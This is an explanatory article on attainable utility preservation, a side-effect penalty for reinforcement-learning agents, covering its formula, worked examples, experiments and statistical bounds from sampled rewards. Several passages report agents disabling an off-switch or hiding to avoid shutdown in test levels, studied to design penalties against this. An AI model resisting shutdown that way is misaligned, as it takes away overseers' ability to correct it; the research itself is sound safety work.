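# Attainable utility preservation: what a few sampled rewards guarantee about a whole class of rewards

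## What does attainable utility preservation measure?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a technique for discouraging side effects in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it reward. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room will seldom think to penalize it for breaking a vase on the way, and could never list every side effect to penalize. AUP removes the need for such a list by penalizing the agent for changing how well it could pursue a few other goals, which the designer may pick at random.

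*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a situation that calls for such a penalty. Designers give an agent a reward function, see it do something they dislike, and correct the function. The agent then optimises the new version, and the cycle repeats. Corrections help only while the agent can still do well by the corrected function. If it has already smashed an expensive machine, a better reward function will not bring the machine back. The agent therefore needs to preserve its ability to optimise a reward function that nobody has yet managed to write down.

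### A robot, a vase and a door

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps is worth γ³ now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

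In a made-up example, a robot faces a closed door with a vase in front of it. It can do nothing, carry the vase aside, or push the door open and break the vase. After carrying the vase aside, it can put the vase back, wait, or push the door open without harm. Once the door is open, a latch holds it there and the robot can only wait. The world has four states: vase in the way, vase aside, door open with the vase whole, and door open with the vase broken. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

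A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The optimal value of a reward function in a given state is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from that state. The AUP literature calls this attainable utility. For example, if a reward function gives 1 for every step in which the door is open, its optimal value is 10 when the door is open. When the door is closed, the optimal value is 9, because the robot needs one step to open it, whatever happens to the vase.

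The optimal action value, or Q-value, is the optimal value with the first action fixed. Q(s, a; R) is the most of reward R that the agent can collect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. When the reward depends only on the state, the Q-value equals the reward in s plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state.

### The penalty

AUP needs two things besides the reward for the task. One is a no-op, written ∅, the action of doing nothing. The other is a finite list of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, Rₙ, which the agent does not pursue and which serve only as measuring instruments. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for action a in state s as

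PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Q(s, a; Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅; Rᵢ) |

Suppose the robot's designer lists two auxiliary rewards, "1 for every step the vase is whole" and "1 for every step the door is open". The robot stands at the start, with the vase in the way, and considers pushing the door immediately.

| Auxiliary reward | Q after pushing at once | Q after doing nothing | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 9 |
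| Door open | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 |

The penalty is 9.9. Carrying the vase aside has a penalty of zero, because it leaves both Q-values the same as the no-op would. Pushing the door after that has a penalty of only 0.9.

The size of these numbers is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a reward function by ten changes nothing about which policy is best, yet it would multiply the penalty by ten. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scaling term, for which they use the total value attainable after the no-op, and subtract the result from the task reward R with a weight λ:

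R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Q(s, ∅; Rᵢ)

At the start, the scale is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the step that opens the door. Without a penalty, it pushes at once, because that returns 1, while the careful route gets the same reward a step later and returns 0.9. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, pushing at once returns 1 − 0.67 × 9.9/18.1, or about 0.63, and the careful route returns about 0.87, so the robot moves the vase.

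The weight λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task reward. Loosely, it expresses how wrong the designer believes the task reward might be. In the example, the robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.2. If λ is above about 20, the robot stands still, because the penalty for even the harmless act of opening the door then exceeds the reward. Between those values, the robot takes the careful route.

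The scaling removes only some of the arbitrariness. Adding 1 to both auxiliary rewards in every state would leave the penalty at 9.9 but raise the scale from 18.1 to 38.1, roughly halving the scaled penalty for the same broken vase. The same paper offers the option of dividing by the penalty of some mild reference action, which removes this dependence too.

Later versions calculate the penalty slightly differently. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) averages over the auxiliary rewards instead of summing, and drops the scaling term. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also averages, but compares the expected auxiliary utilities under the agent's beliefs before and after the agent acts, so that the penalty applies when the agent cannot observe the whole state. In that paper, the penalty is one of five ranked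 objectives in a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown.

### Gains, delays and whose ability counts

Surprisingly, 0.9 of the 9.9 penalty is for an improvement, as pushing at once lets the robot earn more reward for an open door. AUP penalizes this because it uses the "absolute" difference in value, which counts increases as well as decreases. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from a "truncated" difference, which counts only decreases.

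The penalty uses the absolute difference, which counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses, to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so hiding raises its attainable utility for almost every reward compared with doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would ignore these gains, whereas the absolute difference gives hiding a large penalty. This justification came partly after the fact. According to the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the absolute value became part of the method in 2018 because it seemed to work, without a clear principled reason.

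The comparison with the no-op can also miss slow effects. Q(s, ∅; R) assumes that the agent waits for one step and then pursues R as well as it can. If the agent can still disable its off-switch on the next step, it loses little value by waiting, so the penalty for disabling the switch now is tiny. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their usual discount factor of 0.996. They address this by having the agent wait for several more steps in both branches before comparing the values.

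All of these quantities measure what the agent could achieve, but a broken vase matters because of what its owner can no longer do. Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that convenience is a big part of the reason for this choice, because the designer knows the robot's possible actions, while a person's are hard to write down. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, its attainable utility gives some lower bound on theirs. The two are only loosely linked, since a robot might be able to do things its owner cannot.

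### Why arbitrary rewards might stand in for the correct one

In the example, the designer knew to list the vase, but AUP should make that foresight unnecessary. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, regardless of what the state represented. They do not assume that these rewards include the correct one.

They expect this to work because they hypothesize that abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, someone who has gone hiking needs longer to reach the airport, and most other places too. If optimal values for a wide range of rewards are correlated like this, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some arbitrary rewards will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one. The robot's world has a little of this structure. If each of its four states gets an independent random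 reward between 0 and 1, pushing the door at once lowers the attainable utility more often than not, because it permanently closes off three of the four states.

The hypothesis began as an intuition, and Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 he "had no idea" what the formal explanation was. The earlier blog post *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent cannot change its ability to maximise its own utility function without also changing its ability to maximise at least one other. The theorem does not show that most other utility functions are affected, or identify which ones are. The main support has come from experiments, in which five random rewards were enough in small grid worlds and a single one reduced side effects in a much larger game.

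Even a strong correlation describes only what usually happens to a pair of rewards, so the correct reward could be an exception.

### Loss, reward classes and the gap

A guarantee needs a measure of harm at one particular reward. The loss at a reward R is the amount of R that the agent could have attained after doing nothing but can no longer attain after acting:

loss(R) = max(0, Q(s, ∅; R) − Q(s, a; R))

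This is the truncated difference, so gains count as zero. Pushing the door at once has a loss of 9 for "vase whole" and 0 for "door open". The one-sided measure suits the designer's worry that the correct reward has become harder to satisfy. The reason to penalize gains as well is to keep the agent open to correction, which is a separate matter.

Since the correct reward is unknown, a guarantee has to cover a set of candidates, called the reward class. The worst loss is the largest loss for any reward in the class, or the least upper bound if no reward attains it. The class must limit the size of its rewards, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the loss by ten, so without a limit the worst loss of any harmful action would be infinite. If the class contains every reward on the robot's four states with values between 0 and 1, the worst loss of pushing immediately is 9. The loss can't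 exceed 9 because no optimal value in this world exceeds 10, and the damage arrives one step later, so it is multiplied by 0.9. The reward "vase whole" gives a loss of exactly 9.

Three classes matter most for what follows:

- The bounded class contains every reward function whose values lie between two fixed numbers, such as 0 and 1, with no other restriction.
- The linear class contains every reward that is a weighted sum of given features of the state, such as the number of whole vases and the position of the door, with a limit on the size of the weights.
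- The Lipschitz class contains every reward that differs between two states by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, so that similar states have similar rewards.

For rewards on the list, the penalty gives a guarantee. Every term in the sum is at least as large as the loss at its own reward, so an unscaled penalty of 0.9 means that no listed reward has lost more than 0.9. For a reward off the list, the formula alone guarantees nothing. If the designer removes "vase whole" from the list, leaving only "door open", pushing at once has a penalty of 0.9, even though the loss at "vase whole" is still 9. Opening the door after moving the vase has the same penalty, and no choice of λ makes this careful route score higher.

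*Towards a New Impact Measure* avoided this gap in principle by defining the penalty over all computable utility functions, which no practical agent could evaluate. The working method uses a finite list of rewards instead. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats that list as a random sample and the penalty as an estimate of an average over the distribution it was drawn from. But an average can be small even when the attainable value for one reward in the class falls to almost nothing. The designer needs to know about the correct reward, and that may be the one. What does a penalty computed on a few rewards imply about the loss for a reward that may not be among them?

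## How well have a few random rewards worked in experiments?

In most experiments with AUP, researchers build a small world in which the quickest way to finish a task does some particular damage. They leave the damage out of the agent's reward, train one agent with the AUP penalty and one without, and measure how much damage each does. A good result shows that the penalty protected what they measured. It is harder to tell whether it also protected other things, and only a 2022 study tested this directly.

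### Five small levels

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used five tiny grid levels in which the agent can step in four directions or do nothing. In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good. In Damage, the shortest path runs into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, an off-switch shuts the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it. The other two levels, Offset and Interference, test whether the penalty itself causes bad behavior, since an ordinary agent behaves well in them. In Offset, a badly designed penalty leads the agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed.

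For each trial, the researchers drew 30 random auxiliary rewards, and the agent learned the Q-values of all 30 by trial and error over 6,000 short episodes. The agent failed the Options, Damage and Correction tests without the attainable utility preservation penalty, but only Correction with it.

The researchers then varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough in Options. They took this as evidence that optimal values are correlated across rewards. Without that correlation, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

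This is reasonable evidence, but the level is not a demanding test of the penalty. At the study's discount factor of 0.996, a four-step detour reduces the agent's reward for reaching the goal by only 1.6%. The penalty for trapping the crate has to exceed that loss plus any penalty for the detour. A penalty based on five random rewards can be large enough without accurately measuring how much attainable value any other reward would lose.

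The agent fails in Correction because the one-step comparison with the no-op misses the delayed shutdown whatever the auxiliary reward is, so using thirty thousand rewards instead of thirty would leave the penalty just as tiny. Raising λ above 1 did stop the agent from disabling the switch, but at that setting it never finished any level by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative.

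The agent passed all five levels when it planned with a perfect model of each level and compared the two branches after several steps of waiting. This version failed Correction again when the researchers changed it to penalize only decreases in value.

These levels were small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action. The Options level had the most states, and its results worsened the most with fewer auxiliary rewards, according to the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*. This suggested that an agent in a realistic world might need a vast number of auxiliary rewards.

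### One reward in a much larger world

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contain fragile green patterns, which most agents damage because the patterns don't affect their reward.

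SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could never learn the Q-values of a reward that gives each state its own random number. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues therefore generated the auxiliary reward with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on screens collected while the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. The autoencoder compressed each screen to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. They then trained a second network for a million steps to learn that reward's Q-values. Finally, the agent trained on the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

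The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score, and a perfect score is 0. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
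|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build gray patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Each agent was trained on a set of eight levels and tested on the same eight. Results varied considerably between sets of levels, and Turner and colleagues listed this variation among their open questions when they announced the paper. In a separate experiment on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's with the same default settings, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Side effects also tended to increase as the researchers added training levels, although AUP had fewer than PPO even at its worst setting.

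The study also tested a much cruder method, which penalizes the agent for every cell that differs from the start of the episode. With this penalty, the agent caused about as many side effects as with AUP on the first task and fewer on the next two, but it got less task reward on all three. On the fourth task, where cells change on their own, it wandered erratically and usually got no reward. AUP's advantage was therefore that it let the agent do its task while avoiding much of the damage. A low side-effect score by itself is weak evidence that an agent has preserved its ability to pursue other rewards, since a penalty that ignores this ability can lead to a better score than AUP.

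A single auxiliary reward can be enough, but the choice of reward mattered too. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen, side effects on the fourth task fell by 48%, and the agent earned as much reward as with the autoencoder. The pixel-based reward made only a slight difference on the other tasks, and none when the task was to remove red cells. Using the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward left side effects at about PPO's level.

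### Why one reward might be enough

Turner and colleagues again favor correlation as the explanation. They suspect that destroying a green pattern lowers the optimal value of a wide range of rewards, so the damage would show up in almost any one of them. They did not measure this correlation in SafeLife, and the weak results with random pixel weights count against a strong version of the claim. But those results could also be weak because the penalty relies on a network's estimates of the Q-values, which the network may have learned badly.

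Some evidence suggests that poor learning matters. When the researchers let the autoencoder use 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, and built the auxiliary reward from a random weighting of them, side effects usually increased. The learning curves show that these rewards were also harder to learn, so it is difficult to tell whether the increase came from a bad choice of reward or a bad estimate of its value.

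Poor estimates also weaken AUP's guarantee for the rewards on its list. If each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, the true loss for a listed reward can exceed that reward's term in the penalty by up to 2ε.

Using more auxiliary rewards led to fewer side effects in the small grids, but in SafeLife, four or eight did worse than one. The SafeLife result surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain it.

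While varying the number of rewards, the researchers kept the autoencoder's output at its default size of one number. Every auxiliary reward built from it must therefore be that number or a positive multiple of it. The paper does not discuss this, but if the code matched its description, the "eight rewards" were one reward repeated eight times, with a separately trained network for each copy. The experiment would then provide no evidence about eight different rewards, and it would still be unclear why extra estimates of the same values made the agent do worse.

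The third possibility is reward shaping, or adding extra reward to help an agent learn its task. On two tasks, the AUP agent earned more task reward than PPO. A penalty cannot raise the maximum task reward an agent could earn, so it must have helped the agent learn. Turner and colleagues found this intriguing because shaping normally requires knowledge of the task, and their auxiliary reward contained none. If shaping is part of the explanation, side effects may have fallen partly because the agent learned to play more efficiently, and an agent that was already competent would not get that benefit.

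Turner later added a preface to the group's post announcing the results. In it, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, and says rewards act more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. On this view too, a penalty's effect depends on the details of training, and an argument about ideal agents may not predict it.

### A thousand rewards the agent had not seen

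Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested whether AUP preserves the ability to pursue rewards outside its list. They reused Options and Damage, which are small enough for a computer to solve exactly. In each level, they let an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary rewards act for ten steps, and did the same with an ordinary agent. They then revealed a new reward and assumed the agent would pursue it perfectly from wherever it stood. Each agent's score was the total discounted amount of the new reward it collected, including any from the first ten steps.

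The researchers repeated this for 1,000 new random rewards, drawn the same way as the auxiliary ones. They also tried the designer's intended reward, which gives 1 per step at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect, and the negative of that reward. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

| Revealed reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards: share on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
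| 1,000 random rewards: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Negative of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

A score on a random reward can't exceed 250, the value of earning 1 at every step forever, so the average advantage in Options is about 6% of the maximum. On the same scale, a penalty of 2 at every step forever lowers the score by 500. The ordinary agent therefore did almost as much harm to the intended reward as a single permanent side effect could.

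The results for the negative reward, which the agent gets for trapping the crate or hitting the person, are also encouraging. The AUP agent lost a little reward by doing neither in the first ten steps, but it could still do so afterwards. The ordinary agent could not undo its damage when the intended reward was revealed.

In Damage, however, the AUP agent did no better than chance on random rewards. Turner and colleagues write that they do not know why. One possible reason is that the pacing person keeps changing the state of the world. An agent that removes the person can then stay forever in the remaining state with the highest reward, which it could not do before. Hitting the person would therefore help for many random rewards, and an AUP agent that had avoided it could catch up later with little loss. This would explain why the median was close to zero and why a few large gains pulled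 the mean above it.

Damage shows how much a typical reward can differ from the intended one. The ordinary agent's behavior was about neutral for a typical random reward but disastrous for the intended reward. AUP avoided this disaster, but averaging the effects of the ordinary agent's behavior over random rewards would hardly have revealed it.

It is unclear which part of the penalty kept the agent careful. The researchers also tested a version without the absolute value, and the agent behaved identically. As printed, the formula for that version gives the agent a bonus for reducing its average attainable utility, which should have encouraged it to trap the crate. Either the formula contains a misprint or something other than the expected mechanism kept the agent careful.

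The study also presents a theory in which an agent that learns its true reward after a delay should preserve the average over possible rewards.

### When the side effect is a rescue

More recently, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested random rewards in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. They based six grid levels on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their penalty averages over 30 random rewards and counts only decreases in value.

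In the simplest level, a vat stands between the agent and its goal. Adding the penalty raised the share of vats that survived from 3.8% to 99.5%. In a level with several vats, the share rose less, from 50% to 67%.

In another level, a person is trapped inside the vat that blocks the agent's way. The ordinary agent smashed the vat to save time, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. The agent with the penalty avoided smashing the vat, so it rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. Tong and colleagues restored the rescues by adding a separate bonus for raising the value of the same random rewards, calculated from the trapped person's position.

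The low rescue rate is consistent with how AUP defines loss. AUP compares each action with doing nothing (the no-op), so doing nothing always has a loss of zero. An agent that waits beside the vat can still smash it on the next step, so AUP never treats the delay as harmful. Even a perfect guarantee about loss would only limit the damage an agent does by acting, without requiring it to help anyone.

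*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but applies it to scores from evaluators that the designer chooses, instead of to random rewards.

### From one score to other rewards

A side-effect score is close to an extra reward function that the researchers chose in advance and hid from the agent. When AUP does well on it, the researchers learn that the auxiliary rewards were sensitive to that kind of damage in those levels. This is useful because they picked damage that people would plausibly care about, and the auxiliary rewards contained no information about it.

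The result does not extend to a different reward in the same world. In the SafeLife task of removing red cells, an agent could do the task perfectly and leave every green cell untouched, which would give it a side-effect score of 0. Yet completing the assigned task would eliminate nearly all the value attainable under a reward for living red cells.

Some kinds of damage may also barely change the auxiliary reward. In the discussion below the announcement by Turner and colleagues, a reader argued that an autoencoder will probably miss small details, so one person's death in a world full of people might barely change the number it produces. Turner replied that distance was probably a bigger problem, because an effect a mile away from a robot may not change any of its value estimates. SafeLife cannot settle either concern, because the green patterns its agents damage are close by and take up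 a visible part of the screen.

Testing many held-out rewards is a better approach, because it measures performance on rewards that nobody selected by hand. Even so, the AUP agent in Options did no better than the ordinary agent on 220 of the 1,000 rewards, and neither the mean nor the median limits how badly it did on the worst of them. The 1,000 rewards came from the same distribution as the 20 in the penalty, so they are evidence about that distribution. The intended reward looks nothing like a typical draw from it, because it gives the same large penalty in every state where the crate is trapped.

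## What does a random sample prove about the distribution it came from?

If an action leaves thirty random rewards unharmed, it probably leaves most other rewards from the same distribution unharmed too. Elementary probability can quantify "probably" and "most" if the action was chosen independently of those thirty rewards. An AUP agent uses the sampled rewards to choose its actions, so the simple argument must be modified before it applies.

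### One action, fixed before the draw

Take one action in one state, and pick a threshold above which a loss would count as serious. Let p be the share of rewards with a serious loss, meaning the probability that a single random draw has one. The designer doesn't know p. Each draw misses these rewards with probability 1 − p, so K independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^K. If p were larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/K), a clean sample like this would turn up less than 5% of the time. A designer who sees one can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that

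p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

The table applies this formula to sample sizes from the literature. The ten draws come from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). Its future-task method rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks.

| Draws | Where researchers used this number | Share of rewards that may still have a serious loss |
|---|---|---|
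| 1 | SafeLife | 95% |
| 5 | Smallest sample that worked in Options | 45% |
| 10 | Future-task method | 26% |
| 20 | Test on 1,000 held-out rewards | 14% |
| 30 | Default in the five small levels | 9.5% |
| 299 | None of these experiments | 1% |

For large samples the bound is close to 3/K, so halving it takes about twice as many draws. The designer can also use the largest loss in the sample as the threshold. The same formula then bounds the share of rewards with a larger loss.

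The confidence level describes how reliably the procedure rejects actions whose p exceeds the bound. Such an action will pass less than 5% of the time, but this does not mean that 95% of the actions that pass are good. If nearly every candidate is harmful, most of those that pass may be harmful too.

The example of the robot and the vase is simple enough to check the bound against exact figures. Integrating over independent random rewards between 0 and 1 for its four states shows that pushing the door immediately causes some loss for 71% of rewards, a loss above 4.5 for 23%, and a loss above 8 for only 0.9%. In 27% of samples of five rewards, no loss exceeds 4.5. Samples of thirty almost always include a loss above 4.5, but 77% of them include none above 8. From such a sample, the designer would correctly conclude that at most 9.5% of rewards lose more than 8, but the reward "vase whole"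 would still lose 9.

The formula also assumes exact Q-values and a known way of drawing rewards, and the SafeLife experiments satisfy neither assumption well. Their single auxiliary reward came from a trained autoencoder, so the 95% figure refers to the rewards that repeating the random exploration and training could produce.

### What an average adds

AUP's penalty is a sum or an average, and an average carries some information that a count of serious losses leaves out. Markov's inequality uses the mean loss to limit the share of rewards that can have large losses. If a share q of rewards each lose more than t, they alone contribute more than q × t to the mean, so q must be less than the mean divided by t. In the robot's world, the mean loss from pushing the door is about 2.5, so at most 31% of rewards can lose more than 8. The true share is 0.9%, so the bound can be very loose.

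The designer knows only the average over the sample, and has to allow for luck. For K independent losses between 0 and a maximum B, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

mean loss ≤ sample average + B × √(ln 20 / 2K)

The added margin is 22% of B with 30 draws and 55% with five. With one draw it exceeds B, so the result is useless. AUP's average also counts gains, which can only raise it, so it is never below the average loss and can safely be used in its place.

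When all thirty sampled losses are zero, bounding the average loss gives a weaker guarantee than the direct count. The mean is then at most 0.22B, so by Markov's inequality at most 45% of rewards lose more than half of B, whereas the direct count lowers that limit to 9.5%. The average becomes useful when some sampled losses are not zero, for example when one reward in thirty loses a lot and the others lose nothing. A bound on the average also limits the share of rewards above every loss threshold at once. However, narrowing its margin to 1% of B takes about 15,000 draws.

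The average loss does not limit how large the loss can be for a single reward. If the loss is B for one reward in a million and zero for the rest, the average loss is a millionth of B.

### The agent has seen the sample

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards before training the agent, so the premise that the action was chosen before the sample was drawn doesn't hold. The agent searches for actions that look harmless on the sampled rewards, and some of these look harmless only because the sample missed the rewards they harm.

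Suppose 100 vases block a corridor and the agent has to break one to get through. A random reward depends on each vase with probability 10%, independently of the others. For a vase chosen in advance, the chance that none of 30 random rewards depends on it is 4.2%, which is within the 5% error rate that 95% confidence allows. But the chance that at least one of the 100 vases is irrelevant to all 30 rewards is 98.7%, and the agent breaks that vase and gets no penalty. A designer reading the table would conclude that the break affects at most 9.5% of rewards. The true share is 10%, so the designer would be wrong almost every time.

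The error can be larger than half a percentage point. If there are 1,000 vases and each affects 20% of rewards, then 71% of the time the agent finds one that affects none of the 30 sampled rewards. The true share of rewards affected is then 20%, twice the bound.

The standard repair is a union bound, which adds up the chances of being misled by each candidate. If the agent chooses among M candidates, the probability that any candidate with a share above p passes is at most M × (1 − p)^K. Since (1 − p)^K is at most e^(−pK), keeping the total below 5% requires

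K ≥ ln(20M) / p

A world with 100 states and five actions has 500 state-action pairs. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are 5^100 such policies, a number with 70 digits. The bound depends on the number of candidate policies only through its logarithm, so a computer can handle even this case.

| What the agent chooses from | Draws needed to limit the share to 5% | Share that 30 draws can guarantee |
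|---|---|---|
| One action, fixed in advance | 59 | 9.5% |
| 500 state-action pairs | 185 | 26% |
| All deterministic policies | About 3,300 | 99.6% |

Using the exact (1 − p)^K instead of the approximation e^(−pK) would reduce the two larger samples to 180 and 3,197. The union bound may still overstate the number of draws needed, because it ignores overlap. If most of the harmful actions harm the same rewards, a sample that exposes one will usually expose the others.

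The guarantee for state-action pairs is weaker than it looks because each pair may harm a different 5% of rewards. Episodes in *Conservative Agency* last up to 20 steps, so every reward could suffer a serious loss at some step. Small losses can also add up. Lowering the limit to 0.25% per pair would ensure that at most 5% of rewards suffer a serious loss at any of the 20 steps, but this takes 3,685 draws, slightly more than counting whole policies requires.

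Counting policies is impractical when the policy is a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit weights could represent so many policies that the formula requires about 440 million auxiliary rewards. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the Q-values of each auxiliary reward for a million steps.

### Testing with new rewards

It is much more efficient to train the agent on any sample, freeze its policy, and then test the policy on newly drawn rewards. The frozen policy doesn't depend on the test sample, so the simple formula applies however large the network is. Here the loss compares what is attainable after following the policy for a set time with what is attainable after waiting equally long. If the policy causes no serious loss on 59 new rewards, we can be 95% confident that it does so on at most 5% of the distribution. With 299 new rewards, the bound falls to 1%.

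Turner and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,000 held-out rewards. In Options, the AUP agent failed to outscore the ordinary agent on 220 of them, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the share of such rewards in the whole distribution is at most 26%, with 95% confidence. However, this test compares the AUP agent only with another agent, and an agent can outscore a destructive one while still losing a lot compared with doing nothing. If none of the 1,000 rewards had shown a serious loss compared with doing nothing, the upper bound on the share of rewards with such a loss would have been 0.3%, at the same confidence.

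A designer who keeps retraining until a policy passes its test is searching again, so each attempt needs new draws and a share of the 5% allowance for error. With 20 planned attempts, each test needs 120 draws instead of 59 to support the same 5% limit.

An agent could also run a test with 120 new draws before every action. Over a 20-step episode that would take 2,400 draws, far more than the 185 needed for one reusable sample that covers all 500 state-action pairs. Testing with new draws takes fewer draws overall only when the set of candidates is enormous, as with whole policies.

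### Choosing with the sample in view

Engineers face a similar problem when they design a controller against randomly sampled disturbances. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proved a guarantee for choices made with full knowledge of the sample. Their method, now called the scenario approach, applies when a designer chooses n numbers to minimize an objective, subject to a constraint for every value of some uncertain quantity. The designer draws N of these constraints at random and finds the best choice that satisfies them all. If the problem is convex, which means, among other things, that any blend of two permitted choices is also permitted, the probability that this choice violates a new random constraint is on average at most n/(N + 1).

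In the proof, we draw N + 1 random constraints and leave out each one in turn. The solution for the remaining N can violate the omitted constraint only if omitting it changes the solution. In a convex problem with n variables, this is true of at most n constraints, so at most n of the N + 1 solutions violate their omitted constraint. Because the draws are interchangeable, the probability that a solution based on N constraints violates a new one is, on average, at most n/(N + 1).

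Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced this average with a bound that holds at a chosen confidence and cannot be improved in general. One of their examples draws 1,650 random points in a plane and fits the narrowest strip that contains them all, which is described by three variables. With 99.999% confidence, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution, even though it was fitted to those same points. With one variable, their formula reduces to (1 − p)^K, the expression for a fixed action. Limiting the share of the distribution left out to 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 draws for one variable and 311 for ten.

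To use this result, an AUP agent would have to treat each sampled reward as a constraint, such as "lose no more than 1 of this reward", instead of subtracting a penalty. Suppose it has eleven fixed policies and chooses only the probability of using each one. The probabilities sum to 1, which leaves ten free numbers, and the expected loss for every reward is linear in them. The agent could then optimize these probabilities subject to the constraints from 311 sampled rewards, and the guarantee would still hold.

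Choosing a full policy requires more draws. In the world with 100 states and five actions, a policy that may act at random can be described by 500 numbers, which give the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The rules for moving between states impose 100 equations on these numbers, so 400 remain free. The expected total loss is again linear, and the formula gives about 8,700 draws. This is more than the 3,300 for deterministic policies, but it covers infinitely many randomized policies, and a union bound works only for finitely many. The theorem does not extend to a neural network trained by trial and error, because that problem is not convex.

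*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives the scenario approach's average bound from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set reliable error margins for new predictions.

Conformal decision theory, a relative of that method, offers a different guarantee. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a setting that runs from cautious to bold. After each decision the agent observes its loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and becomes more cautious if the loss was above a target and bolder if it was below. If sufficiently cautious settings reliably keep the average loss within the target, the long-run average approaches the target or stays below it for any sequence of events, with no assumption about a distribution. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot crosses a busy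 area and observes how close it came to the pedestrians. AUP's designer has no such feedback, because the loss at the correct reward stays unknown until somebody writes that reward down. The theorem also limits only the average observed loss over time, not the losses across a class of rewards, and a target of 1% would permit one total loss in every hundred decisions.

### The rewards that remain

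Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe the scenario approach as settling for robustness against a large majority of situations, and every sampling bound for AUP has the same limitation. More draws lower the bound on the share of reward functions that may fall outside the guarantee, but no finite number brings it to zero. Even a share of zero would not cover the whole class, because when each state's reward is drawn at random from a continuous range, any particular reward function, including the correct one, has probability zero.

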